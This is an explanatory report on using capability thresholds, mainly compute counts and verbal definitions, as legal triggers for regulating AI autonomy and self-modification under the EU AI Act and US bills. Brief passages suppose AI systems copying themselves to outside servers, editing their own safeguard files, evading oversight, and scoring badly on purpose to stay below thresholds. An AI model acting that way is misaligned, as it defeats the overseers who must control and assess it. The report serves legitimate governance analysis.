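# Capability thresholds as a legal trigger: defining measurable criteria for AI autonomy and self-modification

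## What a legal trigger is and why autonomy is hard to turn into one

A legal trigger is a condition in law that, once met, imposes a duty, a licence requirement or a ban. Speed limits and minimum driving ages are examples. In the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), lawmakers increasingly want the trigger to be a capability threshold, meaning a level of ability in an AI system at which the duty begins. Some laws use the number of arithmetic operations spent training a model as an indirect measure of ability. The European Union, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Several bills in the United States Congress try to describe the ability in words.

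The abilities at issue are acting for long stretches without human direction (autonomy), planning far ahead, and improving AI systems, including the system's own successors. They come up most often with AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal by taking many steps and using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A court, a regulator and a developer would all have to get the same answer from the same test, and no agreed test exists. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) found that the field has no standard way to classify or measure degrees of autonomy. It warns that without one, regulators will apply identical standards to very different agents, burdening some needlessly and leaving others unwatched.

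### The parts of a trigger

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, is a good example because the trigger it used in practice was simple. The order covered "dual-use foundation models".

| Part of the trigger | In Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|
| Thing regulated | An AI model, with the duty on the company developing it |
| Property of concern | Serious risk to security, the economy, or public health and safety |
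| Test | Number of arithmetic operations used in training |
| Cut-off value | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data |
| Who decides | The developer in the first instance, by counting |
| When | As early as the planning stage, since developers can estimate the count before training |
| Consequence | Reports to the federal government |
| Updating | The Department of Commerce, on a regular basis |

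The property of concern differs from the test for it. The order also contained a long verbal definition, which covered models that could, for example, evade human control through deception or help a novice make a biological weapon. But until the Department of Commerce wrote a better test, only the count determined whether the reporting duty applied.

A small change to one part of a trigger can reverse how its coverage shifts over time. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, traces this in California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The May 2024 version covered a model if its training passed 10^26 operations *or* if one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much computing. The final version dropped the performance clause and covered a model only if its training passed 10^26 operations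 *and* cost more than $100 million. The two versions would have covered much the same models on the day of the vote, but the first would have expanded its reach as developers learned to do more with less computing, while the second would have narrowed as computing got cheaper. The final bill also let a state agency change the operation threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could change the dollar threshold.

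The hardest choice in regulating autonomy may be what to regulate. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an agent as a model plus a harness (the instructions and guardrails it runs under), tools, and an environment that determines which files and systems it can reach. A statute about "models" covers only one of these four parts. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at ExxonMobil that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. A supervising program passes work to several sub-agents, including one that detects a gap, one that diagnoses the cause and one that launches the repair. The paper rates each sub-agent at level three on a five-level scale of capability, but the assembled system at level four. If a law applied from level four, an inspector who tested only the separate components would have missed that the system qualified.

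The question of who defines a threshold has also become more pressing in the United States. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Cavello, Garcia and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook for legislative drafters, that legislators must now get definitions right in the statute because they can no longer leave the job to agencies. This slightly overstates the change, because the decision left room for statutes that expressly give an agency the power to define a term. Congress can still create a threshold that an agency can adjust, if the statute expressly delegates that power.

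### Rules, standards and two kinds of error

A police officer told to ticket anyone driving above 55 miles per hour is applying a rule. An officer told to "ensure safe driving" is applying a standard, and has to decide in each case what safe driving requires. The example comes from *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991).

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while courts and regulators decide what a standard requires afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write, but standards take more work to follow and enforce, because every company must guess what a court will later decide. The extra work of drafting a rule is worthwhile when many people do the same thing often. Kaplow treats complexity as a separate matter, so a single number and a hundred-page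 testing protocol are both rules if officials fix them in advance.

On cost alone, advanced AI looks like a case for standards, since a few companies train a few such models a year. But if a standard's content is decided only after the conduct, that may also be after the harm. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 essay, makes this objection to proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) by defining it as whatever could lead to human extinction. The essay argues that such a ban would take effect only once no one was left to enforce it. It recommends thresholds as precise as those in nuclear arms control, which are set at 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres.

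The argument is stronger against after-the-fact fines than against vague wording, because a licensing office can apply even a vague standard before a company proceeds. The nuclear analogy also makes the task look easier than it is. The nuclear figures come from inspection practice and export controls more than from outright bans, and they work because plutonium is itself the dangerous ingredient and can be weighed. The essay suggests AI thresholds for autonomous replication, acquiring resources at scale, and systematic deception, but only as illustrations, and none of these has a ready measure comparable to weight.

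A drafter who wants a rule must usually settle for a proxy that is easier to measure than the property of concern. Schauer calls such a rule an entrenched generalisation. For example, a minimum driving age of sixteen stands in for "only responsible people should drive". The fit is poor near the cutoff, since some fifteen-year-olds would drive well. The age limit is a rule only to the extent that officials apply it even when it gives the wrong result. If they waived it in those cases, it would be a rule of thumb, and each decision would depend on the official's judgement of responsibility.

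The misfit can be over-inclusion, which catches cases the law had no reason to catch, or under-inclusion, which misses cases it was written for. Officials can correct over-inclusion more easily. Schauer observes that a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign can easily admit a guide dog, but stretching the sign to cover bears and pigs looks like making up a new rule. Similarly, a regulator could exempt a harmless model above the line more comfortably than it could regulate a dangerous one below it. That gives some reason to set a proxy's threshold low and let developers show that their models should be exempt. A rebuttable presumption works this way, because the simple fact leads to the legal conclusion unless the affected party disproves it.

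How low to set the cut-off is a separate question. Suppose developers release 200 models, 10 of them dangerous, and a regulator must choose between two cut-offs on some proxy. The lower one catches 40 models, 8 of them dangerous, and the higher one catches 12, 5 of them dangerous. Assume each needless review counts as a loss of 1 unit.

| | Low cut-off | High cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Needless reviews | 32 | 7 |
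| Dangerous models missed | 2 | 5 |
| Total cost if each miss costs 20 | 32 + 40 = 72 | 7 + 100 = 107 |
| Total cost if each miss costs 5 | 32 + 10 = 42 | 7 + 25 = 32 |

The low cut-off is better if one miss is as bad as 20 needless reviews, and the high one is better if it is only as bad as 5. The two come out equal where 32 + 2*m* = 7 + 5*m*, with *m* as the number of needless reviews that are as bad as one miss, so the break-even point is about 8.3. Engineers can improve the counts in the upper rows by improving the proxy. They cannot measure *m*, because it is a judgement about how bad the harm would be and how much inconvenience is worth bearing to avoid it. People will disagree about it partly because developers bear the burden of needless reviews, while the public bears most of the harm from misses.

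The example also assumes that nobody reacts to the cut-off. Goodhart's law, a maxim from economics, holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Suppose the low cut-off would catch eight dangerous models, but the developers of three adjust their designs to fall just under it without making them less dangerous. The regulator still conducts 32 needless reviews but now misses five dangerous models, and at 20 per miss the total rises from 72 to 132. That is a worse result than the high cut-off gives when nobody adjusts to it. Training compute is exposed to this problem twice, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out, because it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. The essay on AGI bans compares the likely behaviour of AI companies to corporate tax avoidance, where firms with audited books and good lawyers achieve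 most of what the law was meant to prevent.

### What a legal definition has to do

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) derives six criteria for legal definitions from European and American law. A definition must not be over-inclusive, because that would violate the principle of proportionality, or under-inclusive, because the law would then fail in its purpose. It must also be precise and understandable, which European courts require under the principle of legal certainty and American courts under the vagueness doctrine. It should be practicable, meaning that officials can apply it with little effort using information they usually have, and flexible enough to still work as technology advances.

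Schuett judges "artificial intelligence" over-inclusive, under-inclusive and vague as a legal term, and advises lawmakers to define the source of the risk instead, which may be a technical approach, an application or a capability. In his scoring, definitions by capability pass four of six tests. They fail the two on inclusion because an ability alone is a poor indicator of danger. For example, an industrial robot and a vending machine can both physically manipulate their surroundings. He suggests combining elements, such as a capability and a particular use.

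Schuett gives capabilities a good mark for precision because many of them are binary, such as whether a machine can move physical objects. Autonomy, however, comes in degrees. It also has several meanings, and existing legal texts shift between them without acknowledging it. The definition of AI that Congress enacted for the Defense Department in 2018 includes any system that performs tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight". This could mean a system that is able to work without oversight, one whose owner has chosen not to oversee it, or one that in fact ran without oversight on a particular occasion. The ambiguity mattered little while the definition served mainly to coordinate a large bureaucracy, but it would matter a great deal if the definition decided who needs a licence.

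### Three meanings of autonomy

Autonomy is usually attributed to "agents", a word with no settled definition. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed the research and found the word applied to systems that merely call a tool, systems that pursue a multi-step objective independently, and systems that change their behaviour over time. For a legal trigger, it is more useful to distinguish what a system can do unaided, what people permit it to do unaided, and what it actually does.

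Autonomy as ability is a property of the system that developers can test for before release, while autonomy as permission is a choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines the second kind as the extent to which developers design an agent to run without its user's involvement, and grades it by the user's role, from operator (who directs everything) through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. On this definition, a trivial program that does sums in the background all day has more autonomy than a highly capable agent that must consult its user before every step. The ExxonMobil team uses both meanings. Its data-repair system rates a four for capability, but the company runs it at three on a separate scale of permitted autonomy, with a person approving consequential steps, because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data downstream.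 The company could lower the permitted level to two without changing the system.

Zheng and colleagues want levels clear enough that different reviewers reach the same conclusion. A statute would need that consistency, whereas reviewers inside a company can meet to discuss their disagreements. Zheng and colleagues have not yet studied how much reviewers' judgements vary between applications.

Autonomy as observed conduct is the hardest of the three to see from outside, so the best evidence comes from a developer's own logs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on Claude Code, a widely used agent that writes and edits software. Claude Code can serve as a test case for a hypothetical law that applies to any AI system which "operates autonomously for more than one hour".

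Read as ability, the law applies. The evaluation organisation METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model available in the product at the time, could complete tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours, succeeding about half the time. (Those are hours of human work. The model may finish sooner, and the hypothetical law does not specify whose hour it means.)

If autonomy means what a system is permitted to do without approval, it depends on the customer. By default, the user must approve each action. New users turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. A law using this definition would therefore cover the same software for one user and not for another.

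If the law is read as referring to conduct, it rarely or never applies. The median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds. Even the 99.9th percentile was only about 45 minutes, after nearly doubling between October 2025 and January 2026.

Another problem with clock time as a legal test is that a faster, arguably more worrying system would fall further below the threshold. A version of the model that generates text 2.5 times faster could do the same 45 minutes of work in about 18. Approval is also an unreliable measure. Experienced users approved less but interrupted more, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for newcomers, which suggests that many had switched from approving each step to monitoring the work as a whole. Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require a human to approve every action. That advice suits Anthropic, which sells the product, but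 the logs do show that counting approvals would misjudge how much supervision takes place.

None of the three readings is simply the right one, and the choice among them determines other parts of the trigger. A law about ability can apply before release, but it also covers capable systems that their owners tightly restrict. A law about permission is easy to check because the regulator can read the setting, but a user can change that setting after the check. A law about conduct comes closest to what people fear, but it can apply only once the system is in use, and even then the developer may not have the facts. For example, Anthropic can reconstruct whole sessions in its own coding product, but it cannot reliably link separate requests from customers who build their own agents on its models.

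### Four meanings of self-modification

Self-modification, a term that covers at least four different things, is even harder to turn into a legal trigger than autonomy. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) complain that the research vocabulary ("self-refine", "self-reward", "self-evolve") conflates fundamentally different ambitions, and they identify measurement good enough for governance as the most neglected part of the field.

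One form of self-modification is a system changing its own weights, the numbers set during training that largely determine how a model behaves. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI (2026)* advises developers to keep this out of commercial systems altogether, because a system that can change its weights could in principle change its own objectives.

A system can also modify itself by editing its own software, memory or instructions while its weights stay fixed. This is already common. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents (2026)* separates changes to an agent's assets (its tools, skills and stored notes) from changes to its architecture, the code that organises how it works. A drafter has to decide how minor a change can be and still count as self-modification. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems (2026)* excludes an agent that just appends every conversation to a file but includes one that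 selects and revises what it remembers. Without a distinction like this, a statute on self-modification would cover any chatbot that saves its history. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI (2026)* also distinguishes changes by how long their effects last. An agent may correct itself within a task and forget the correction, carry the change into later tasks, or change the procedure by which it makes later changes, and only the third kind of change compounds.

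Self-improvement can also mean research on a successor, which is what most people who worry about recursive self-improvement have in mind. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes it as an AI system designing and creating a better system, which then creates a better one again. The "self" here is close to a figure of speech. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats it as purely structural, meaning only that AI feeds back into the making of AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the loop can run through human researchers, automated graders and many separate agents without any program rewriting itself. A ban on systems that modify themselves would not cover this research, since the older model stays unchanged while the new one trains.

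The remaining meaning of self-modification is a system changing its own safeguards, such as the list of actions for which it needs permission. Those safeguards are often stored in the harness, alongside ordinary instructions. Removing a spending limit may therefore be the same technical act as correcting a file path, just on a different line of the same file.

Schuett's own proposal shows how much the wording of a legal definition affects which systems it covers. Looking ahead to regulation of AGI, he suggested defining recursive self-improvement as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". This plausibly covers an assistant that gets better at booking meetings by tidying its notes. It is doubtful that it covers a model that designs its replacement, since the performance that improves is the replacement's. The definition leaves open what must improve and who must drive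 the improvement, the two questions that give *What Improves, Who Drives It (2026)* its title.

The coding agent fits some of the four meanings and not others, as it did with the three. Suppose it keeps a file of project notes, which it updates as it learns and rereads at the start of each session. It is editing its own memory but not changing its weights. Whether it can alter its safeguards depends on whether it can write to the file that lists its permissions, which may be the customer's decision. Whether it does research on a successor depends on who is using it. A bank may use it to maintain payment software, while an engineer at the company that trained it may use it, with the same weights and settings, to write the code that trains the next model. No test of the model would distinguish these uses, so a trigger aimed at successor research would have to apply to the activity or the company.

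## The EU AI Act: a computing-power threshold backed by capability criteria

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bases its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on the model itself, regardless of how customers use it. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude do. All providers of such models, broadly the companies that develop them and put them on the European market, must publish a summary of the training data. The smaller group of providers whose models meet the Act's trigger for "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

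### High-impact capabilities

Under Article 51, a model is in the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the European Commission, the EU's executive body, decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The presumption at 10^25 operations applies to the first condition. It treats training compute as evidence of high-impact capabilities, so compute is a proxy for a legal threshold based on capability.

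The capability threshold is relative. Under Article 3, a model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as "the most advanced" general-purpose models, so the threshold rises whenever a better model appears. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm this reading. They do not bind the courts, but they show how the Commission will enforce the Act.

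A relative bar can stop covering a dangerous autonomous ability as the leading models improve. Suppose the best model of one year can just manage to copy itself to outside servers and keep running there. It falls in the class of models with high-impact capabilities. Three years later, a small company releases a model with the same ability, but the leading models are by then far ahead. The new model would fall outside the class, even if the world's servers were no better defended. The leading model always qualifies, however little harm it can do. A relative bar therefore suits a law meant to concentrate on a handful of leading companies much better than a law against a particular dangerous ability.

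Article 51 calls for the Commission to evaluate capabilities with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The Commission had not specified any when it issued its guidelines in July 2025. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (February 2026) described an internal note in which the Commission made reviewing the compute threshold one of its priorities for the year and lowered the priority of the systemic-risk criteria.

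Until the Commission acts, a developer has to notify it only when a model passes the compute threshold or when the developer has heavily modified a model that already had high-impact capabilities. A model that matched the leading ones with half of 10^25 operations would arguably meet the legal definition, yet its developer would have no duty to tell anyone.

### Counting the operations

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing-power threshold or learning that it will. Providers allocate computing power well before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the run starts. If the estimate falls below the threshold, they must keep tracking the total.

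The guidelines describe two ways to make the estimate. One starts from the design of the model:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *C* is training compute, *P* the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* the number of tokens (fragments of text) in training. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens gives

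6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25,

which is more than three times the line. Those figures are close to the ones Meta published for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. With the same amount of text, a model would reach the line at about 111 billion parameters.

In the other method, which is based on hardware, the provider multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. For example, 16,000 chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, running for 70 days at 38 per cent of peak, also come to about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The result depends heavily on that share. At 50 per cent, which the Commission assumes in its own examples, the same run would come to 4.8 × 10^25.

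Providers may use either method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure they report. A company that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24, and so sends no notification, may have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. This margin matters much more for a model designed to fall just below the threshold than for one that is three times over it.

The Commission has also had to decide which computing counts.

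| Counts toward the total | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning the model | Evaluations and adversarial safety testing |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing weights that the developer builds into the model | Training a "parent" model whose outputs teach the new one |
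| | Research that helps only through what the staff learn from it |

### Rebutting the presumption

A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue in its notification that the model is an exception and should not be in the class, but the provider bears the burden of proof. It can submit benchmark results, or forecasts if training is unfinished, and the Commission assesses whether this evidence "manifestly" calls the presumption into question. The duties apply while the Commission decides. If it accepts the argument, the model leaves the class, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

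The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for rebuttal, whether the provider has already reduced the risks or only plans to. Of the three meanings of autonomy, the Act therefore uses ability and disregards permission, so a company cannot take a model out of the class by requiring approval for every step it takes.

Rebutting the presumption should get easier over time. The Commission considers how far a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP is much less likely to be among the most advanced in 2026 than it was in 2024. Rebuttals let the Commission correct over-inclusion one model at a time, but each correction requires a filing from the provider and a reasoned decision from the Commission. No decision on a rebuttal appears to be public.

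### Designation

Under the second route, the Commission can designate a model that falls below the computing-power threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it must consider: the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, the results of benchmarks and evaluations, and the model's reach among businesses and other users. Benchmarks and evaluations include the model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and the tools it has access to.

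The only firm number in the Annex is for reach. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Annex gives no unit, scale or minimum for autonomy. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for "an overall assessment" of the criteria, so an official could give autonomy great weight in one case and almost none in the next.

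Such vagueness would be a serious defect in a criminal ban, but it matters less here. When the Commission designates a model under Annex XIII, the provider's duties start only when the Commission informs it of the decision, so no company has to guess in advance whether its model is autonomous enough. However, the Commission has to find the model and build a case before any duty exists. Six months after designation, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. By contrast, a provider that crosses the compute threshold and fails to notify the Commission has duties from the crossing, and the Commission can fine it.

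As of late 2026, the Commission does not appear to have designated any model or published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much autonomy would count toward designation in practice.

### The case for a compute line

The main advantage of compute is that a developer can count operations before training begins. Testing autonomy requires a finished model, tools, and tasks that may take days. According to Recital 111, people may understand a model's full range of capabilities only after its release. Counting operations also costs little, which matters for the many smaller companies that have to check whether the Act covers them.

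Disputes about how much computation went into training a model are also easier to settle. Two engineers with the same computer logs should get figures within the 30 per cent margin, whereas evaluators asked how autonomous a model is might not even agree on what to measure. With a given method, a developer that trains less to lower the count usually gets a weaker model, while a company can rewrite a product description to avoid a verbal definition without a comparable sacrifice.

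Counting operations is also better than counting parameters. The Commission uses a second, lower threshold of 10^23 operations as an indication that a model is general-purpose, provided it can generate language, or images or video from text. In the Commission's examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the threshold because it took 7.5 × 10^22 operations to train, while one with only 600 million parameters exceeds it at 1.3 × 10^23 because its developer used eleven times as much text. The Commission does not treat this figure as conclusive either. A model that only transcribes speech does not count as general-purpose, even if it took 10^24 operations to train, because it performs a narrow set of tasks.

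### What the count misses

Better training methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that this requirement halved about every eight months for language models between 2012 and 2023. If that continued for three years, 4.4 × 10^23 operations would achieve what 10^25 had achieved at the start. An early example is V3, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, released in December 2024. According to DeepSeek's technical report, V3 used 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Applying the formula to the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the Act's threshold. In DeepSeek's published tests, V3 nevertheless performed roughly as well as GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models.

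Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can also keep a capable model below the threshold. Suppose a company uses the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example to write a trillion tokens of training text. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 8 × 10^23 operations. The company then trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, including the new text, which takes 1.8 × 10^24. The counted total is 2.6 × 10^24, about a quarter of the threshold. The 3.6 × 10^25 operations used to train the parent model are not counted, although much of the smaller model's ability may come from that training. The smaller model will usually be weaker than its parent, but the count doesn't show by how much.

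For autonomy, the most important omission is probably the computing used when people run the model. Developers can get better results from the same weights by letting a model work longer, or by running several copies and choosing the best answer. If the 400-billion-parameter model generated 10 million tokens over a long task, it would use roughly 8 × 10^18 operations. It would have to do more than four million such tasks to match the computing used in its training. Even if the law counted these operations, a task like this would barely change the total, so a different training figure would not solve the problem.

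The threshold also covers too many models, because training budgets have grown. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, an article for the legal news service MLex, Bertuzzi (2026) described the threshold as based on 2023 technology and reported that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. Counts of the models already above it vary widely. The consultancy Tech Jack Solutions put the number of "notable" models at 12 in April 2026, but in May its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) gave a figure above 30. It attributed both figures to Epoch AI, and the restriction to notable models may explain part of the difference. Outsiders have to estimate training compute because most leading developers no longer publish their parameter and token counts. The Stack, a technology news site, reported in 2025 that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the lower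 threshold of 10^23 and another 126 that might be.

### A power to update that nobody has used

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds and add benchmarks when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The Commission has said it could change the computing-power figure or introduce additional thresholds.

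The Commission has been considering a change since at least July 2025, when Bertuzzi (2025) reported that it would brief member states on its plans in September and that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. In April 2026, Bertuzzi found that the Commission had still not committed itself. The EU did amend other parts of the Act in 2026, but the official consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

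The threshold is hard to revise partly because there are reasons both to raise it and to lower it. Training budgets are growing, so it would have to rise to single out the most advanced models again. But training is also becoming more efficient, so it would have to fall to catch strong models trained with less computing power. Raising it fits the Act's relative definition better, but the Commission would then have to cover efficient models through its power of designation, which it has apparently never used.

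### "Varying levels of autonomy"

The Act also uses the word "autonomy" in its definition of an AI system, which is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a system needs only "some degree of independence" rather than any particular level of autonomy, so the requirement excludes only systems designed to run entirely under manual control. A program that needs a person to enter every input still meets the requirement if it produces the output by itself, so the requirement does not distinguish a spam filter from an agent that works unattended for a day.

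The guidance also uses "autonomy" in more than one sense. "Designed to operate" refers to a developer's choice, but the Commission also links autonomy to what a system can do, such as interact with its surroundings and work with little human intervention. The difference hardly matters while the minimum level of autonomy is so low. But a legislator who copied the phrase into a licensing law would have to choose one meaning and then define the levels, because neither the Act nor the guidance does.

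Self-modification has even less legal effect. Under the definition, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", which the Commission explains as self-learning that changes the system's behaviour during use. Because of the word "may", a system that never learns after release and one that learns constantly are equally within the definition. (The Act has separate rules for models and systems that someone modifies later.)

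### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice more directly addresses the abilities that worry lawmakers. Independent experts drafted it, the Commission published it in July 2025, and providers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter lists capabilities that signatories must consider when they look for systemic risks, including operating autonomously, planning over long horizons, evading human oversight, self-replicating or self-improving, and automating AI research and development. The Code lists self-improvement separately from the automation of research, two meanings of self-modification that other texts conflate.

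A provider uses the list only once its model is in the class, so the list does not determine which models the Act covers. The Code requires each signatory to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that its model has not yet reached. It does not set a test or a cut-off for any item on the list. Each company may therefore have a measurable threshold for a capability such as autonomous research, but it writes the threshold itself and may use a different test from its competitors.

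The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can demand documents and run its own evaluations, and Hungary has proposed stationing EU safety teams inside the companies. But Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that companies still decide for themselves what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. That would help a regulator compare companies, though two of them could still test the same model in good faith and reach different results. According to the Commission's guidelines, outside evaluators may at first use inconsistent methods, and the AI Office may need to set out a common approach.

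Enforcement is too recent to have settled any of this. The duties began to apply in August 2025, with an extra two years for models already on the market, but the Commission gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also covers an open letter in which three civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to check those claims, including the compute figures.

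Models kept for internal use raise a further problem, especially for self-improvement, because a developer's most capable model may spend months writing code for its successor before any customer sees it. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies against assuming that whatever stays in-house is out of scope. Another passage of the preamble, Recital 97, could support this warning, since it exempts a model used for purely internal processes only if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others. The EU's Court of Justice would have to decide whether building the next commercial model is "essential" in this sense.

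### A capability test on paper

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, has commissioned a proposal for measuring high-impact capabilities directly. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests combining scores from several existing benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects), GPQA-diamond (graduate-level science questions), the hardest level of MATH (competition problems) and HumanEval (short programming exercises). Models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others. Principal components analysis, a statistical method, finds the weighted combination of scores that captures most of the difference between models, and this becomes the measure of capability. The regulator then chooses a reference model, whose score sets the threshold.

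As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the four tests have weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and the reference model scores 70, 50, 60 and 90. Its combined score is 66. A new model with scores of 80, 60, 40 and 80 also has a combined score of 66, so it reaches the threshold even though it is much worse at mathematics.

With fixed tests and weights, a regulator and a developer could run the same procedure and expect nearly the same result. The test would catch efficient models that the compute count misses, and the regulator could update the threshold as models improve by choosing a new reference model. The proposal leaves that choice to the enforcement authority as a matter of law, policy and risk that no statistical method can settle. However, the test would come later than a compute count because it needs a trained model or a reliable forecast. Developers could also train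 their models towards public benchmarks, or make them score badly on purpose to stay below the threshold. Leading models were already close to full marks on HumanEval and MATH when the study appeared, so those tests could no longer distinguish the best models from good ones.

A more basic problem is that the four benchmarks are poorly suited to measuring autonomy. They all consist of short, self-contained questions, and a model can score well on them without being able to carry out a task that takes days. The regulator could add longer tasks, but in a combined score a good result on science questions would offset a poor one on long tasks, just as science offset mathematics in the example. A law aimed at autonomy would need a separate score for it, with its own cut-off.

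## Federal bills in the United States that define superintelligence in words

Several bills in the United States Congress describe the abilities they are meant to control in words rather than setting a test score. Most are aimed at superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. None has become law. No AI bill that House committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

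### The Hawley–Blumenthal definition

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in September 2025. The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has all three of the following characteristics, or "can easily be modified to exhibit" them. The AI can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives. It can match or exceed people across most domains or tasks. And it might be able to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control.

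A good test case is a hypothetical coding agent of late 2026 that can finish software jobs that would take a skilled engineer a day, has web access, and rereads and rewrites a file of notes as it works.

| Words in the bill | What is missing | Why the agent might qualify | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|---|
| "long stretches of time" | A unit, and whose time counts | The job would take a person a day | The agent finishes in an hour |
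| "effectively" | A success rate | It completes most jobs | It fails often enough to need checking |
| "open-ended environments" | A test | It can use the whole web | It works on one company's code |
| "broad objectives" | A test | "Keep our software secure" | "Fix this error" |
| "human cognitive performance" | The person to compare it with | It beats the average adult | It loses to specialists |
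| "easily be modified" | A limit on time, money and skill | An engineer can add tools in an afternoon | New abilities may take months of training |

The first characteristic at least makes clear that the senators mean autonomy as ability rather than permission, because it concerns what the AI "can enable a device or software" to do. The phrase also covers a model together with the harness and tools around it, so a developer could not escape the definition by arguing that the bare model does nothing until someone connects it to a computer.

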